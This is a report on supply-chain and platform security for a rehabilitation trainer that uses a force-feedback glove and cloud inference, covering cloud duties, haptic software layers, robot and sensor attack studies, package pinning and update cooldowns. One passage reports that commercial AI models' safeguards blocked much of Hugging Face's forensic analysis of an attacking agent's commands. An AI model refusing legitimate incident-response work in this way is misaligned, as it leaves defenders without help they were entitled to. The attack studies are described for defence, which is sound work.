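Cloud companies generally secure the platform while customers secure what they put on it, a division the companies call "shared responsibility". The boundary depends on the service. For example, a customer who rents a bare machine has to update its operating system, but a customer of an inference service does not. The breaches at Hugging Face and Vercel, the exposed service at Modal and the NVIDIA flaws show how these duties are divided.

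| What the customer uses | Provider's duties | Customer's duties | What the customer usually cannot inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share of a GPU server | Update the container toolkit; put a strong barrier between tenants | Run only trusted images; ask what separates tenants | The host's software and the other tenants |
| A place to run their own code, as at Modal | Secure the platform beneath the code | Require a login for anything that runs commands | The provider's internal controls |
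| A model and dataset hub | Isolate its workers; limit their credentials; check published files | Record the hashes of important files; replace tokens after a breach | Who has read a private file |
| A hosting service that stores keys, as at Vercel | Control staff accounts and the outside tools connected to them | Mark keys as sensitive; know what each one opens | Which outside tools the provider's staff have connected |

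The division is less clear than the table suggests. Vercel's customers could protect a variable by marking it as sensitive, but Vercel decided how to treat unmarked variables. Modal's customer left a service unsecured, but a provider can make that mistake harder by requiring a login unless the customer turns it off. Safer defaults also help customers who don't read the documentation.

The matters in the last column are the larger difficulty because a customer has to judge them from what the provider reports. Suppose the trainer's inference company runs its model on shared GPU servers. The developers can encrypt the connection and leave patients' names out of their requests. They can ask whether each customer gets a separate virtual machine, request an outside auditor's report, and write into the contract how soon the company must tell them about a breach. But they can't see whether someone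 updated the toolkit last night, and the audit report would describe the company's practices during an earlier period.

Customers also learn about breaches late. Hugging Face's notice came a week after the agent's first recorded action. Customers whose tokens were taken on the first day could not have responded during that week unless they had noticed unusual activity on their own accounts.

### Depending on the same few providers

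If the trainer's developers send every request to two inference companies, so that one can take over if the other fails, an interruption becomes much less likely, but the chance that somebody steals patients' measurements nearly doubles. Suppose each company has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, an illustrative figure, and that the breaches are independent. The chance that both suffer one in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, so the clinics would almost always have a working service. But both companies hold the measurements, and the chance that at least one of them suffers a breach is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%.

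Developers could avoid most of that extra exposure by sending requests to the second company only when the first fails, but they would still have to protect another account and key.

Like packages, providers can fail together. Wiz describes the NVIDIA toolkit as the backbone of many GPU services across all the major cloud providers, so two competing companies may run the same flawed version at the same time. If a shared flaw had a 0.5% chance of compromising both companies in a year, the chance of both being compromised would be at least fifty times the 0.01% calculated above. Model hubs create a similar dependence, since Google's and Microsoft's catalogues both offer models from Hugging Face.

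Dependence on a provider can also hamper the response to an attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the agent's commands with commercial AI models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. It now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one.

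## Haptic devices and the software behind them

A force-feedback device turns numbers from a program into forces on a person's body, often a thousand times a second, so someone who alters those numbers can cause a physical effect remotely. A breach at the trainer's inference company could expose patients' measurements, but a malicious change to the glove's software could also make the glove push on their fingers.

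Many haptic products, including most game controllers, only vibrate, and a wrong vibration is unlikely to injure anyone. The glove is riskier because it resists movement, and the patient's hand may be too weak to overcome the resistance.

### From firmware to application

When a patient closes a finger on a virtual ball, firmware inside the glove reads the finger's position. A driver passes the reading to a runtime on the laptop, which is a background program that several applications can share. The exercise program gets the reading from the runtime, calculates a force using functions from a developer kit, and sends a command back through the same layers to a motor. These layers form the haptic software stack, though some products combine two of them or leave one out.

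| Layer | What it does | Real examples | How an outsider could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Reads the sensors and sets the motor currents | The code inside a haptic stylus, a glove or a Meta Quest headset | Breaking into the maker's build or update server |
| Driver | Connects the device to the operating system | 3D Systems' Touch Device Driver | Replacing the installer on the maker's website |
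| Runtime | Shares the device among applications | SenseGlove's SenseCom; bHaptics Player | Publishing a malicious update with a stolen credential |
| Developer kit | Gives programmers functions for reading positions and setting forces | 3D Systems' OpenHaptics; Force Dimension's SDK; the open-source CHAI3D | Tampering with the kit's source code or build |
| Engine plug-in | Connects the kit to a game engine | Device makers' plug-ins for Unity and Unreal | Hijacking the publisher's account or uploading a lookalike |
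| Application | Decides what the user should feel | The rehabilitation trainer | Compromising a dependency or the trainer's own pipeline |

Device makers often offer drivers and kits as installers on their own websites, so package managers don't track them. The trainer's developers could pin the versions of all 300 of their packages and still install whatever driver the glove's maker offers that day.

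An attacker in a lower layer can affect more programs and hide the change better. A malicious plug-in affects only the applications that include it, so a therapist might notice that the glove works normally with everything else. Malicious firmware affects every application and could report a force of 2 newtons (N) to the laptop while the motor applies 5 N, so the trainer's logs would look normal.

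The choice of kit also affects how much developers can check. OpenHaptics has a low-level interface, where a program sends forces directly, and a higher-level one, where the program describes objects and the kit calculates the forces. Developers who use the higher-level interface have no force calculations in their own code to review.

### How an altered number becomes a wrong force

Programs often simulate a solid surface as a stiff spring, known as a virtual wall. The force is

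*F* = *kx*

where *x* is how far the fingertip has moved past the surface and *k* is the wall's stiffness. If *k* is 1,000 newtons per metre (N/m) and the fingertip is 2 mm past the surface, the force is 1,000 × 0.002 = 2 N, about the weight of 200 grams.

An attacker could change *k* or make the driver add 3 mm to every position. The second change would make the same touch produce 5 N, but someone reviewing the code that calculates the force would find nothing wrong.

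A virtual wall can also start to vibrate because the computer doesn't update the force continuously. It reads the finger's position once every *T* seconds and holds the force steady until the next reading, so on average the force matches where the finger was *T*/2 seconds earlier. If the finger moves into the wall at speed *v*, it is about *vT*/2 deeper than the position used to calculate the force, and the wall pushes back too weakly by *kvT*/2. On the way out, the wall pushes too strongly by the same amount. The finger therefore gets back more energy than it put in, which can't happen with a real wall.

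Friction-like resistance in the device, called damping, can absorb the extra energy. A device with damping *b* resists motion with a force of *bv* in both directions, so it absorbs the surplus if *b* is greater than *kT*/2. In the 1990s the engineers Colgate and Schenkel derived the full condition:

*b* > *KT*/2 + |*B*|

Here *b* is the device's physical damping, *K* is the wall's stiffness (the *k* above), *T* is the time between readings, and *B* is virtual damping, a speed-dependent resistance that the software adds to make the wall feel less springy. Virtual damping helps during slow movements. But the software estimates speed from past positions, and in a very fast vibration the estimate lags so much that the added force can push with the motion instead of resisting it, so virtual damping counts against stability in the condition.

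Suppose the glove has a physical damping of 0.7 newton-seconds per metre (N·s/m), a virtual damping of 0.1 N·s/m and a loop that runs 1,000 times a second, so *T* is 0.001 seconds. The condition requires physical damping above 1,000 × 0.001/2 + 0.1 = 0.6 N·s/m, so the glove meets it. The table shows how changing one value at a time affects the wall.

| Change | Force with the finger still, 2 mm past the surface | Damping must exceed | Does 0.7 meet the condition? |
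|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 N | 0.6 N·s/m | Yes |
| Stiffness doubled to 2,000 N/m | 4 N | 1.1 N·s/m | No |
| Loop slowed to 500 times a second | 2 N | 1.1 N·s/m | No |
| Position reads 3 mm too deep | 5 N | 0.6 N·s/m | Yes |
| Stiffness cut to 200 N/m | 0.4 N | 0.2 N·s/m | Yes |

The condition guarantees that the wall cannot generate energy, whoever is holding the device. Breaking it doesn't make vibration certain, because a firm grip adds damping, but a stroke patient's weak hand may add very little.

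An attacker could slow the loop unintentionally and without changing the haptic code. If the loop runs on the clinic's laptop, a cryptocurrency miner like the one in the infected Ultralytics releases could delay it by using processor time.

### Cases from a mouse, a game engine and two robot makers

The closest documented cases involve products that resemble haptic devices or share their software. None involved a maker of force-feedback devices, so they show only how an attack on such a maker could work. The infected mouse tool is the only one of these cases in which an attacker is known to have reached customers through a supplier.

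In July 2025 Endgame Gear, which makes gaming mice, confirmed that its website had offered an infected configuration tool for its OP1w 4k v2 mouse from 26 June to 9 July. The download contained XRed, malware that records keystrokes and gives an attacker remote access. Users noticed that the file was larger than it should have been and that its properties named another company's driver. Checking the web address would not have protected customers, because the file was on the company's own site. The malware targeted the computer, not the mouse, so it would have worked just as well in the installer for a haptic driver.

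The game engine Unity had an accidental flaw, CVE-2025-59489, which the company disclosed in October 2025. It affected programs built with any version since 2017.1. On Android, a malicious app could use a start-up option meant for virtual-reality software to make a Unity program on the same device load a library the attacker chose. The library then had the same permissions as the program. Unity said it knew of no attacks that used the flaw. Fixing the engine didn't fix programs already built with it, so developers had to rebuild or patch each one and publish it again. If a clinic used an exercise program that was no longer maintained, that program would have kept the flaw.

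Unitree's Go1, a four-legged consumer robot, had undocumented remote access. *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a disclosure by the security research group AHA!, reports that the manufacturer, or anyone else with the right key, could take complete control of the robot through the CloudSail service. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists one affected firmware version, whose name contains the date 11 May 2022, almost three years before the disclosure. Sabouri's survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) also reports that the robots kept a continuous connection to the manufacturer's servers.

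A customer who installed only genuine Unitree firmware would still have been exposed to this access, and could not have known who held the key. Nobody had to break into Unitree to add it.

*CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 6.6 out of 10. The scoring system covers effects on data and computer systems but not injury to people. Sabouri calculates that a 50 kg robot moving at 3 metres a second carries about 225 joules of energy, enough to injure someone severely. A 12 kg robot, the lightest in the survey's comparison, would carry 54 joules at that speed. A team that prioritised fixes by severity score could easily rank a flaw in a moving machine too low.

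LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics software, had an accidental flaw in the component that lets a robot use a model on another machine. The robot sends observations to a server and receives actions back, much as the trainer exchanges measurements and settings with the inference company. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), versions through 0.5.1 loaded these messages with pickle, a format which can run code when loaded, and neither encrypted the connection nor checked who was sending. An attacker who could reach either end over the network could run code there. INCIBE lists a severity of 9.3 under the current scoring system and 9.8 under the previous one.

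Hugging Face had created safetensors to avoid this danger in model files, but that format doesn't protect messages between programs. The Hacker News (2026) reports that LeRobot had nearly 24,000 stars on GitHub, which shows interest in the project but not how many robots an attacker could have reached.

### XR developers and headset firmware

Many haptic devices work with headsets for extended reality (XR), which covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Perception to Protection*, interviewed 23 professional XR developers for about 90 minutes each. Thirteen said, based on their own or colleagues' experience, that XR developers tend to rely blindly on third-party packages. One said that people use programming interfaces "without really knowing what's under it". Thirteen also worried about third-party services, such as motion trackers, whose inner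 workings they couldn't see.

For developers whose applications used machine-learning and haptic services, the interview guide included a question about whether these services came from third parties and what threats they might introduce. Cai and colleagues did not publish separate results for this question, so the study does not show how developers regard third-party haptic software in particular.

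The researchers counted haptic feedback among nine types of sensitive XR data because it can reveal what a user is doing and what state they are in. Four developers said they had never considered the consequences of using or collecting it, and one called it "a very niche and new thing". The developers named an average of 2.1 types of sensitive XR data that their applications collected before seeing the list, and recognised 4.8 after seeing it.

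A malicious plug-in in a local application, meaning one for a single user or without network functions, can often open its own network connection, at least on an ordinary laptop. Ten developers, though, thought data in local applications was inherently safe. Even if the trainer's developers kept all their recordings on the clinic's machine, they would still need to know what the glove's plug-in does with the recordings.

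Five developers thought attacks that cause disorientation or discomfort mattered less because users could take off the headset or close their eyes. Cai and colleagues object that this leaves users to protect themselves. The objection is stronger for a force-feedback glove, because users can't stop a motor by closing their eyes, and a patient with one weak hand may need help taking the glove off.

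These counts are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes developers make than of how common those mistakes are. The researchers contacted 412 qualified developers and interviewed 23 of the 34 who signed up, so developers interested in the subject may have been more likely to take part.

One developer, who supplied headsets as part of a medical service, said that government customers such as the US Department of Veterans Affairs wanted a full view of the data the devices collected. More awareness wouldn't solve this problem, because the headset makers' software was closed and the developer couldn't inspect it or vouch for it.

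Outside researchers can still examine some of that closed software. For *Virtual Reality, Real Problems*, Simhadri and Farrukh (2025) collected more than 300 versions of Meta and Pico headset firmware released from 2019 to 2024. Both companies build their systems on modified versions of Android, so they inherit its flaws and have to add each fix to their own version. The average Quest 3 release contained 131 apps and 3,351 compiled programs and libraries.

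Simhadri and Farrukh found that the headset makers were often slow to adopt newer versions of Linux, the core of Android. The firmware often lacked standard protections that make memory errors harder to exploit, and it left some system settings exposed to untrusted apps. These weaknesses can affect safety as well as privacy. For example, an attacker who controls the operating system could disable the warning a headset gives before its wearer walks into a real wall.

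Missing protections make an attack easier but don't show that one took place. The evidence also concerns Meta far more than Pico, since 321 of the 329 versions in the researchers' table were for Quest headsets. It applies even less to haptic gloves, whose firmware is usually much smaller and doesn't run Android. A glove maker has less code to secure, but may also have fewer people to secure it and fewer outsiders looking for flaws.

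### Altered commands on a surgical robot

In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) measured the effects of interfering with commands to the Raven II, a two-armed research robot for remote surgery. The surgeon moves the controls of a console, and the robot copies the movements and sends back video and haptic information. The researchers put their own computer on the network between the console and the robot. Students then used the robot to move three rubber blocks across a pegboard, a simplified version of a standard surgical exercise.

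Small delays made the task much harder. Three participants took between 33 and 65 seconds with no added delay, and between 72 and 745 seconds with random delays that averaged between a tenth of a second and half a second. Bonaci and colleagues put the average slowdown at fivefold, though their times for these three participants work out at nearly sevenfold. When the researchers dropped 55% or more of the individual commands, participants had trouble grasping the blocks, and at 90% the robot was almost unusable.

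Participants coped surprisingly well with altered commands. Even when the arms' movements were completely inverted, they adjusted within about 1.5 seconds and finished the task. Random combinations of changes caused mistakes, such as dropped rubber blocks and arms that left the permitted area. The participants knew that an attack might come, though not when, so a surgeon who suspected nothing might react more slowly. In surgery, even 1.5 seconds of wrong movement could injure the patient.

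The researchers could also take over the robot entirely. After reading a single message from the console, their computer could send commands that the robot treated as the newest, and the robot then ignored the surgeon's commands. As a safety feature, the Raven II's software stops the whole robot if a command would move an arm too fast or too far, so the researchers could stop it by sending one such command. By repeating the command, they could keep anyone from restarting it.

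Encrypting the messages and checking who sent them would prevent many of these attacks with little computing overhead. In the researchers' test, encryption used about 3,000 kilobytes of extra memory and caused no noticeable rise in processor use. But encryption doesn't protect the programs that send and receive the messages. Bonaci and colleagues gave less attention to attacks on those programs because hospitals would probably monitor physical access to the equipment, but an attacker who corrupts a software update doesn't need physical access.

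In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) put malicious code in the control software of the Raven II surgical robot. The code stayed inactive until the surgeon was operating, then altered commands after the software had checked them for safety but before they reached the motors. This made the arms jump suddenly or the robot halt. The experiment shows what a compromised component could do, but because the malicious code was already in place at the start, it doesn't show how an attacker would get it there.

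The same team built a detector that used a mathematical model of the robot's motors and arms to predict the effect of each command. A simple range check may accept a command that would be harmless if the arm were still but is dangerous because the arm is moving fast. The model takes that motion into account. The detector caught and blocked malicious commands with an average accuracy of 90%. It has to run after the malicious code, because otherwise it would check the command before it was altered.

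### False readings from touch sensors

Robots with touch sensors face a related danger because they use contact measurements to decide how hard to grip. A robot that closes its hand until the sensor reads 2 N will squeeze with 3 N if the reading is 1 N too low. If the reading is 1 N too high, it will stop at 1 N and may drop the object.

Wang, Wang and colleagues produced such errors with radio waves in *GhostTac* (2026). The waves induce a voltage in the sensor's wiring, and the amplifier turns part of it into a steady offset that looks like a real force. The researchers raised and lowered the readings of all 15 sensors they tested, which came from eight manufacturers, and could make 13 of them stop working.

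The researchers then mounted a hand with touch sensors on a robot arm and gave it objects to grasp. When the interference lowered the readings, the hand deformed a paper cup and a silicone model of a human hand. When the interference raised them, the hand dropped glass bottles and an intravenous infusion device. Both kinds of attack worked in all ten trials. With a larger antenna, the researchers made the robot squeeze a bottle from up to 3 metres away. In other tests, they did so through a window, a wooden door and a wall. Fast movement would weaken the effect, and the attacker first needs to study an identical sensor.

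Some touch sensors contain a small magnet in a soft layer and measure force by how far the magnet moves. Makers correct for outside magnetic fields by subtracting the signal that neighbouring sensors share. *PhantomTac* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defeated this correction with magnets half a millimetre thick, hidden under an ordinary sticker on the object. The field of a tiny magnet right next to the sensor varies too much over a few millimetres for the correction to work.

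In one test, a robot arm picked up a small carton and stopped tightening its grip when it measured 1.3 to 2 N, which normally took 6.5 seconds. With a tag that raised the reading, it stopped after 4.5 seconds, before it had a firm hold, and dropped the carton. With a tag that lowered the reading, it kept squeezing until about 9 seconds and crushed the carton. A false reading also caused a humanoid robot to knock over a vase. The tag that raised the reading worked in more than 95% of trials when the gripper landed within 8 mm of the intended spot.

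Both experiments attacked the sensors physically, with radio waves or magnets, so they are evidence of the harm false readings can do, not of a supply-chain route. Zhang and colleagues suggest that someone could attach a tag while sorting parcels. That would be a supply-chain attack in the everyday sense, but the attacker wouldn't alter any part of the robot. Malicious firmware or a malicious driver could report the same false numbers without an antenna or magnet, from any distance, and on every robot that installed the update.

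The physical defences would not help against such an update. Wang and colleagues recommend shielding the sensor and varying the timing of its measurements, but compromised firmware could change a reading after the sensor had measured it correctly. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing the touch reading with other signals, such as the current in the gripper's motor. A low touch reading with a high current would suggest a problem. This check could also expose a compromised sensor, but if both readings pass through the same malicious driver, an attacker can make them agree.

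### Force limits outside the software stack

A force limit is independent only if the haptic software stack cannot change it. A weaker motor provides such a limit, as does a mechanical stop that keeps a finger from bending too far, or a separate circuit that caps the motor's current regardless of firmware commands. A maximum in the trainer's settings file is not independent, nor is one in the glove's firmware if an update can raise it.

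Capping the current limits the force because a motor's force is roughly proportional to its current. If the glove's motor produces 2 N at the fingertip for each ampere, a circuit that allows no more than 1.5 amperes keeps the force to 3 N or less. In the earlier example, the doubled stiffness would then produce 3 N instead of 4 N, and the false position 3 N instead of 5 N. Both are still more than the intended 2 N, so the cap has to be low enough that the most force it allows is safe for the weakest patient.

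The cap would keep each push to 3 N, but it would not stop the vibration caused by a slower loop. A separate timer could cut the motor's power whenever commands arrive late. The maker could also raise the glove's physical damping from 0.7 to 1.2 N·s/m. This would meet the stability condition in every row of the earlier table, but the glove would feel more sluggish when the patient moved freely.

Cutting the power is reasonable for a glove, because the fingers can then move freely, but it could be dangerous for a machine that is holding something up or operating on a patient. On the Raven II, brakes on three joints of each arm engage when the power fails, so the tool stays in place. The repeated stops that Bonaci and colleagues caused also show that an attacker can exploit a safety system that halts the machine too readily. Reducing an excessive force to a safe level lets the session continue,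 as long as the device also warns the therapist that it has done so.

The patient also needs a way to stop the glove. A switch within reach of the other hand that cuts the motor's power directly would work even if every layer of the software were compromised. A stop button on the laptop's screen would not, because its command goes through the same software.

A force limit does not protect against a force that is too small or a measurement that is wrong but plausible. If an attacker cut the virtual wall's stiffness to 200 N/m, a patient pressing 2 mm into it would feel 0.4 N instead of 2 N and could spend weeks on exercises that were too easy. Clinic staff could check for this by pressing the glove against a separate force gauge, which should read about 2 N at the same virtual depth. The test would reveal a constant error, but not malicious code that activates only after a real session has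 begun, as Alemzadeh and colleagues' code did.

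## Choosing components and controlling updates

The rehabilitation trainer's developers can't inspect all 300 of its packages, the glove's firmware or the inference company's servers. But they decide which of these to use and when to accept a new version. Most of the attacks described so far depended on such a decision.

### Six questions to ask before adopting a component

It helps to ask first whether the component is needed, because if it isn't, the other questions are unnecessary. Suppose the developers want a library that draws one chart in the therapist's report and brings in 39 other packages. Without it, the trainer has 260 packages instead of 300. At the earlier illustrative risk of 0.0005 per package, the chance of at least one compromise in a year falls from about 14% to 12%. The developers could probably draw the chart with a page of their own code, though they would then have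 to maintain it.

If they do need the component, they should find out who maintains it and how the maintainers release it. PyPI's *LiteLLM* page for version 1.83.7 shows that the upload used trusted publishing and lists the repository it came from. A later upload without those details would deserve suspicion, as mistralai 2.4.6 did. But the details do little to rule out an attacker who controls the pipeline, as LiteLLM's users learned in October.

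Next, the developers should check what access the component will have. A Python library gets every permission of the program that loads it, so the chart library could read patients' recordings even though it only draws lines. The developers also need to know how they would replace the component, which is much easier to work out before the rest of the trainer depends on it. Finally, they should name the person who will watch for security notices, because notices can easily be missed when the whole team shares the job.

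The answers are patchy for every kind of component, and the gaps differ.

| Component | What the developers can find out | What they usually cannot find out | How hard it is to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python library | Its source code, release history and publishing method | How well the maintainers guard their accounts | Often easy |
| Model from a hub | Its file format, its publisher's account and its accuracy on their own recordings | Whether someone planted a backdoor in training | Easy to swap, slow to test again on patients' movements |
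| Haptic developer kit | The installed version and whether the maker signed the driver | What the closed driver and firmware do, and who can reach the device remotely | Very hard, since a new kit may require a new glove |
| Cloud inference service | The contract, audit reports and its replies to test requests | Whether the provider has patched its servers, and who has read the data | Manageable if only one small part of the trainer talks to it |

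The developers should give a component less access when they know less about it. Rejecting every component they have unanswered questions about would leave them with almost nothing. They can, for example, run the grip model without a network connection and leave patients' names out of requests to the inference company. They can't limit the haptic kit's access as much, because its driver needs high privileges to work, so they should ask the glove's maker their questions before buying.

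The question of who will watch is hardest to answer for the model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected 312,868 security discussions about AI projects from Hugging Face and GitHub for *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, an academic paper that shares its main title with the Plexal report. They analysed a sample of 753 by hand and found that problems with models and data often had no concrete solution, and that suggested fixes were often indirect. A developer can usually wait for a corrected version of a flawed library, but may have to find another model if the grip model misjudges certain patients.

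### What OpenSSF Scorecard measures

Researching 300 packages by hand is impractical, but OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, automates part of the work. It scores a project's public repository from 0 to 10 on each of about twenty checks. For example, it checks whether the project has been active in the last 90 days, whether a second person reviews changes, whether rules protect the main branch, and whether any automated step could let an outsider run commands in the pipeline.

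The overall score is a weighted average. Checks for critical risks have a weight of 10, those for high risks 7.5, medium 5 and low 2.5. Consider just four of them. A project that gets 10 for maintenance, code review and branch protection (7.5 each), but 0 for dangerous automated steps (10), scores

(7.5 × 10 + 7.5 × 10 + 7.5 × 10 + 10 × 0) / 32.5 ≈ 6.9

The marks for individual checks are more useful than the total. The total looks respectable even though the project has the kind of weakness that let an attacker into Ultralytics' pipeline. The zero would lower the total even less if all the checks were included.

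Scores predict vulnerabilities poorly. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan et al., 2023) used Scorecard results for npm and PyPI packages to predict how many vulnerabilities outsiders had reported in each. Maintenance, code review, branch protection and a published security policy were the strongest predictors, but the models explained only 9% to 12% of the variation. Packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities.

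Popular projects tend to have better procedures, but they also attract more people who look for flaws, and a security policy tells those people where to report them. An abandoned package may have no reported vulnerabilities because nobody has looked. The study is therefore weak evidence against practices such as code review, but it is a good reason not to treat a project that scores 8 as twice as safe as one that scores 4.

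It is even weaker evidence about compromise, because a count of reported flaws doesn't include stolen passwords. The settings that Scorecard checks can also change quickly. In October, the attacker switched off protection on LiteLLM's release repository less than two hours before the malicious release, so a score from the previous week wouldn't have shown the change. Scorecard also can't assess closed haptic drivers, cloud services or model weights.

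### Pinning, lock files and private mirrors

Once the developers have chosen a component, they need to control which copy they get. If they install LiteLLM without specifying a version, the installer normally fetches the newest one, regardless of who published it.

Unpinned installations of LiteLLM were common in March. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in 2 hours and 32 minutes. That is about 780 times a minute, compared with an average of about 1,700 for all versions of LiteLLM. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations were unpinned. The estimate is rough because it compares one morning with a weekly average. PyPI's timing also supports the longer of the two estimates of how long the March exposure lasted, rather than LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes.

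Pinning LiteLLM to version 1.83.7 keeps out later releases, but it relies on the registry or mirror to supply the right file for that version. It also requires a specific version number rather than a movable Docker tag such as "main-stable", which Cornelißen lists among the tags that led to infected images in October.

Developers who pin a hash don't have to rely on the version label. PyPI lists two files for LiteLLM 1.83.7, a source archive and a ready-to-install package, each with its own hash. The package's SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long and begins with 5784a1d9. If someone changes a single byte of the file, the hash no longer matches and the installer rejects it. But the check only shows that the file is the one the developers pinned. If they had recorded the hash of 1.107.0 while it was on PyPI, their installer would have accepted the malware.

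A lock file applies this to the whole installation. It lists the exact version and hashes of all 300 packages, including the 280 that the developers didn't choose. PyPI warns that pip's "freeze" command, a common shortcut, doesn't produce a proper lock file because it records versions without hashes.

Lock files protect only the software they list. The trainer's lock file would leave out the glove's driver and probably the tools in the build pipeline, where the LiteLLM compromise began. Dholakia and Jaffer responded in March with a plan to pin the pipeline's packages and add-ons to verified hashes as well.

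Pinning protected some LiteLLM users that month. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU, repeats the company's statement that its official Docker image was unaffected because it used pinned dependencies. In October the malicious code was in the official image itself, so only users who had pinned an earlier image were safe.

An organisation can run a private mirror, its own store of approved packages, and block its machines from using the public registry. This prevents dependency confusion if the mirror never looks up the organisation's private package names elsewhere. It also keeps builds working when a publisher deletes a package. But a mirror that copies new releases automatically will also copy malicious ones, and may keep supplying them after the public registry has withdrawn them.

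All of these methods also hold back corrections. LiteLLM 1.83.10 was the package's second most downloaded version of the last quarter, with 8.9 million downloads, according to pepy.tech's statistics page *litellm*, although the newest release in early December was 1.108.26. LiteLLM has since fixed a flaw that could let outsiders past the proxy's login under certain conditions, but the patch for the 1.83.10 line is a separate release, so anyone still pinned to the original 1.83.10 doesn't have it. Many of those downloads may come from programs that never run the proxy, or from a few busy build systems, but a pin that nobody revisits will eventually keep a known flaw in place.

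### How long to wait before updating

A cooldown is a rule against installing a new release until it has been public for a set time, such as the three days in PyPI's example. The developers can set the rule once on each machine, and the installer then ignores anything newer. The cooldown limits which files they can consider at the next update, whereas pinning fixes the file they use today.

Waiting before installing a new release helps if somebody finds and removes a malicious release before the wait ends. Removal was quick in most of the Python cases with good figures.

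| Malicious release | Date | Time available | Covered by a one-day wait? | Covered by a seven-day wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | December 2022 | About 5 days | No | Yes |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | December 2024 | About 12 hours | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | March 2026 | About 2½ hours | Yes | Yes |
| telnyx, a telephone-service library | March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes | Yes |
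| mistralai 2.4.6 | May 2026 | About 3 hours | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes | Yes | Yes |

A one-day wait would have avoided every attack on the list except torchtriton. The list is biased, though, because it contains only attacks that someone noticed. Malware that stays inactive for a month would outlast either wait, and so would a harmless-looking package that later fetches its instructions from the attacker's server.

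The cost of waiting appears when the new release fixes a flaw. Let *r* be the time when the fix comes out, *w* the length of the wait and *a* the time of the first attack. A team that installs the fix as soon as its rule allows is exposed to attack for

*r* + *w* − *a*

or not at all if the result is negative. In April 2026 attackers tried to exploit a flaw in LiteLLM's proxy that let outsiders query its database. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, gives the main times. LiteLLM published its advisory on its own repository at 21:14 UTC on 20 April. GitHub's global database, which many alerting tools read, listed it at 16:17 on 24 April. The security company Sysdig saw the first attack at 04:24 on 26 April, 36 hours and 7 minutes after that listing.

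LiteLLM released the fix, version 1.83.7, before the advisory. For a team that waits to install updates, the worst case is that the fix came out just before 21:14 on 20 April.

| Wait | Earliest installation of the fix | Compared with the first attack Sysdig saw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 April, 21:14 | 5 days 7 hours before |
| One day | 21 April, 21:14 | 4 days 7 hours before |
| Three days | 23 April, 21:14 | 2 days 7 hours before |
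| Seven days | 27 April, 21:14 | 41 hours after |

A seven-day wait could have left a proxy vulnerable for 41 hours after attacks began, while a three-day wait would have ended before the attacks started. If the fix came out before 04:24 on 19 April, even the seven-day wait would have ended in time. The margin depends heavily on how long a project waits to disclose a flaw after releasing the fix. Sysdig could have missed earlier attacks. It saw no sign that the attacker used any stolen keys.

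A mirror can also delay updates. Anaconda builds and distributes its own copies of Python software, and its package page, *litellm*, dates its builds of 1.83.7 to 30 April, four days after the first attack. Users who relied on Anaconda had to wait for those builds even if they had no cooldown.

Security fixes can be exempted. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, do this by default, according to PyPI. But a tool can apply the exemption only if the release is identified as a security fix. A tool that relied on GitHub's global database could not have identified LiteLLM's fix until 24 April, nearly four days after LiteLLM published its own advisory. LiteLLM's release notes, *v1.83.7-stable*, describe new features and bug fixes but don't mention this flaw, so a person reading them wouldn't have known either.

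Attackers can learn more by reading the changes to the code. The full list of changes in LiteLLM 1.83.7 included a one-line entry about a safer database query for looking up tokens, which an experienced attacker could recognise as a clue to the vulnerability. For this reason, LiteLLM now gives fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities to users of its private registry first, while everyone else gets them when the changes become public.

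An exemption creates its own risk if it relies on the publisher's description, because someone who has hijacked a package can call the malicious version an urgent security fix. It is safer to exempt a release only when an advisory in an independent database names it, and to have a person compare the new code with the old before installing the release on anything that holds important keys.

Waiting is also less useful against ordinary faults than it seems. LiteLLM labelled version 1.100.0 stable on 5 September, but it had a fault that could use up a server's memory during an outage, and one customer's service went down. The company corrected the fault in 1.100.1 on 9 September. A team with a seven-day wait could have installed the faulty version from 12 September, but not the corrected one until 16 September. Registries remove malware but usually leave faulty releases in place, so a team that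 relies only on a waiting period can install a fault before it is allowed to install the correction.

A wait of one to three days seems reasonable for the trainer's ordinary updates, with a quick manual route for security fixes. A longer wait might suit a chart library that never touches the network, but it would be a poor fit for an internet-facing AI gateway, particularly one that changes as fast as LiteLLM. The release tracker page *BerriAI/litellm* on releasealert.dev lists an average of 17 hours between releases, including test versions, so a seven-day wait would hold back about ten releases at any time.

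### What happens if everyone waits

Critics object that if everyone waited three days, nobody would run a new release during that time, and the malware would appear on the fourth day. In their view, people who wait are relying on others to install the release sooner.

The March attack on LiteLLM supports the objection. McMahon found the malware because he had installed it and his machine ran out of memory. PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If everyone had used a cooldown, McMahon's machine would have kept working, and the discovery might have taken longer.

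Defenders of cooldowns reply that researchers and automated scanners would still inspect new releases if every ordinary user waited to install them. PyPI works with outside researchers who scan packages regularly. In the telnyx case, reports from a group of trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine, and in October a researcher at Upwind reported the malicious LiteLLM release within 27 minutes. Researchers can also run new releases on isolated machines that hold nothing worth stealing.

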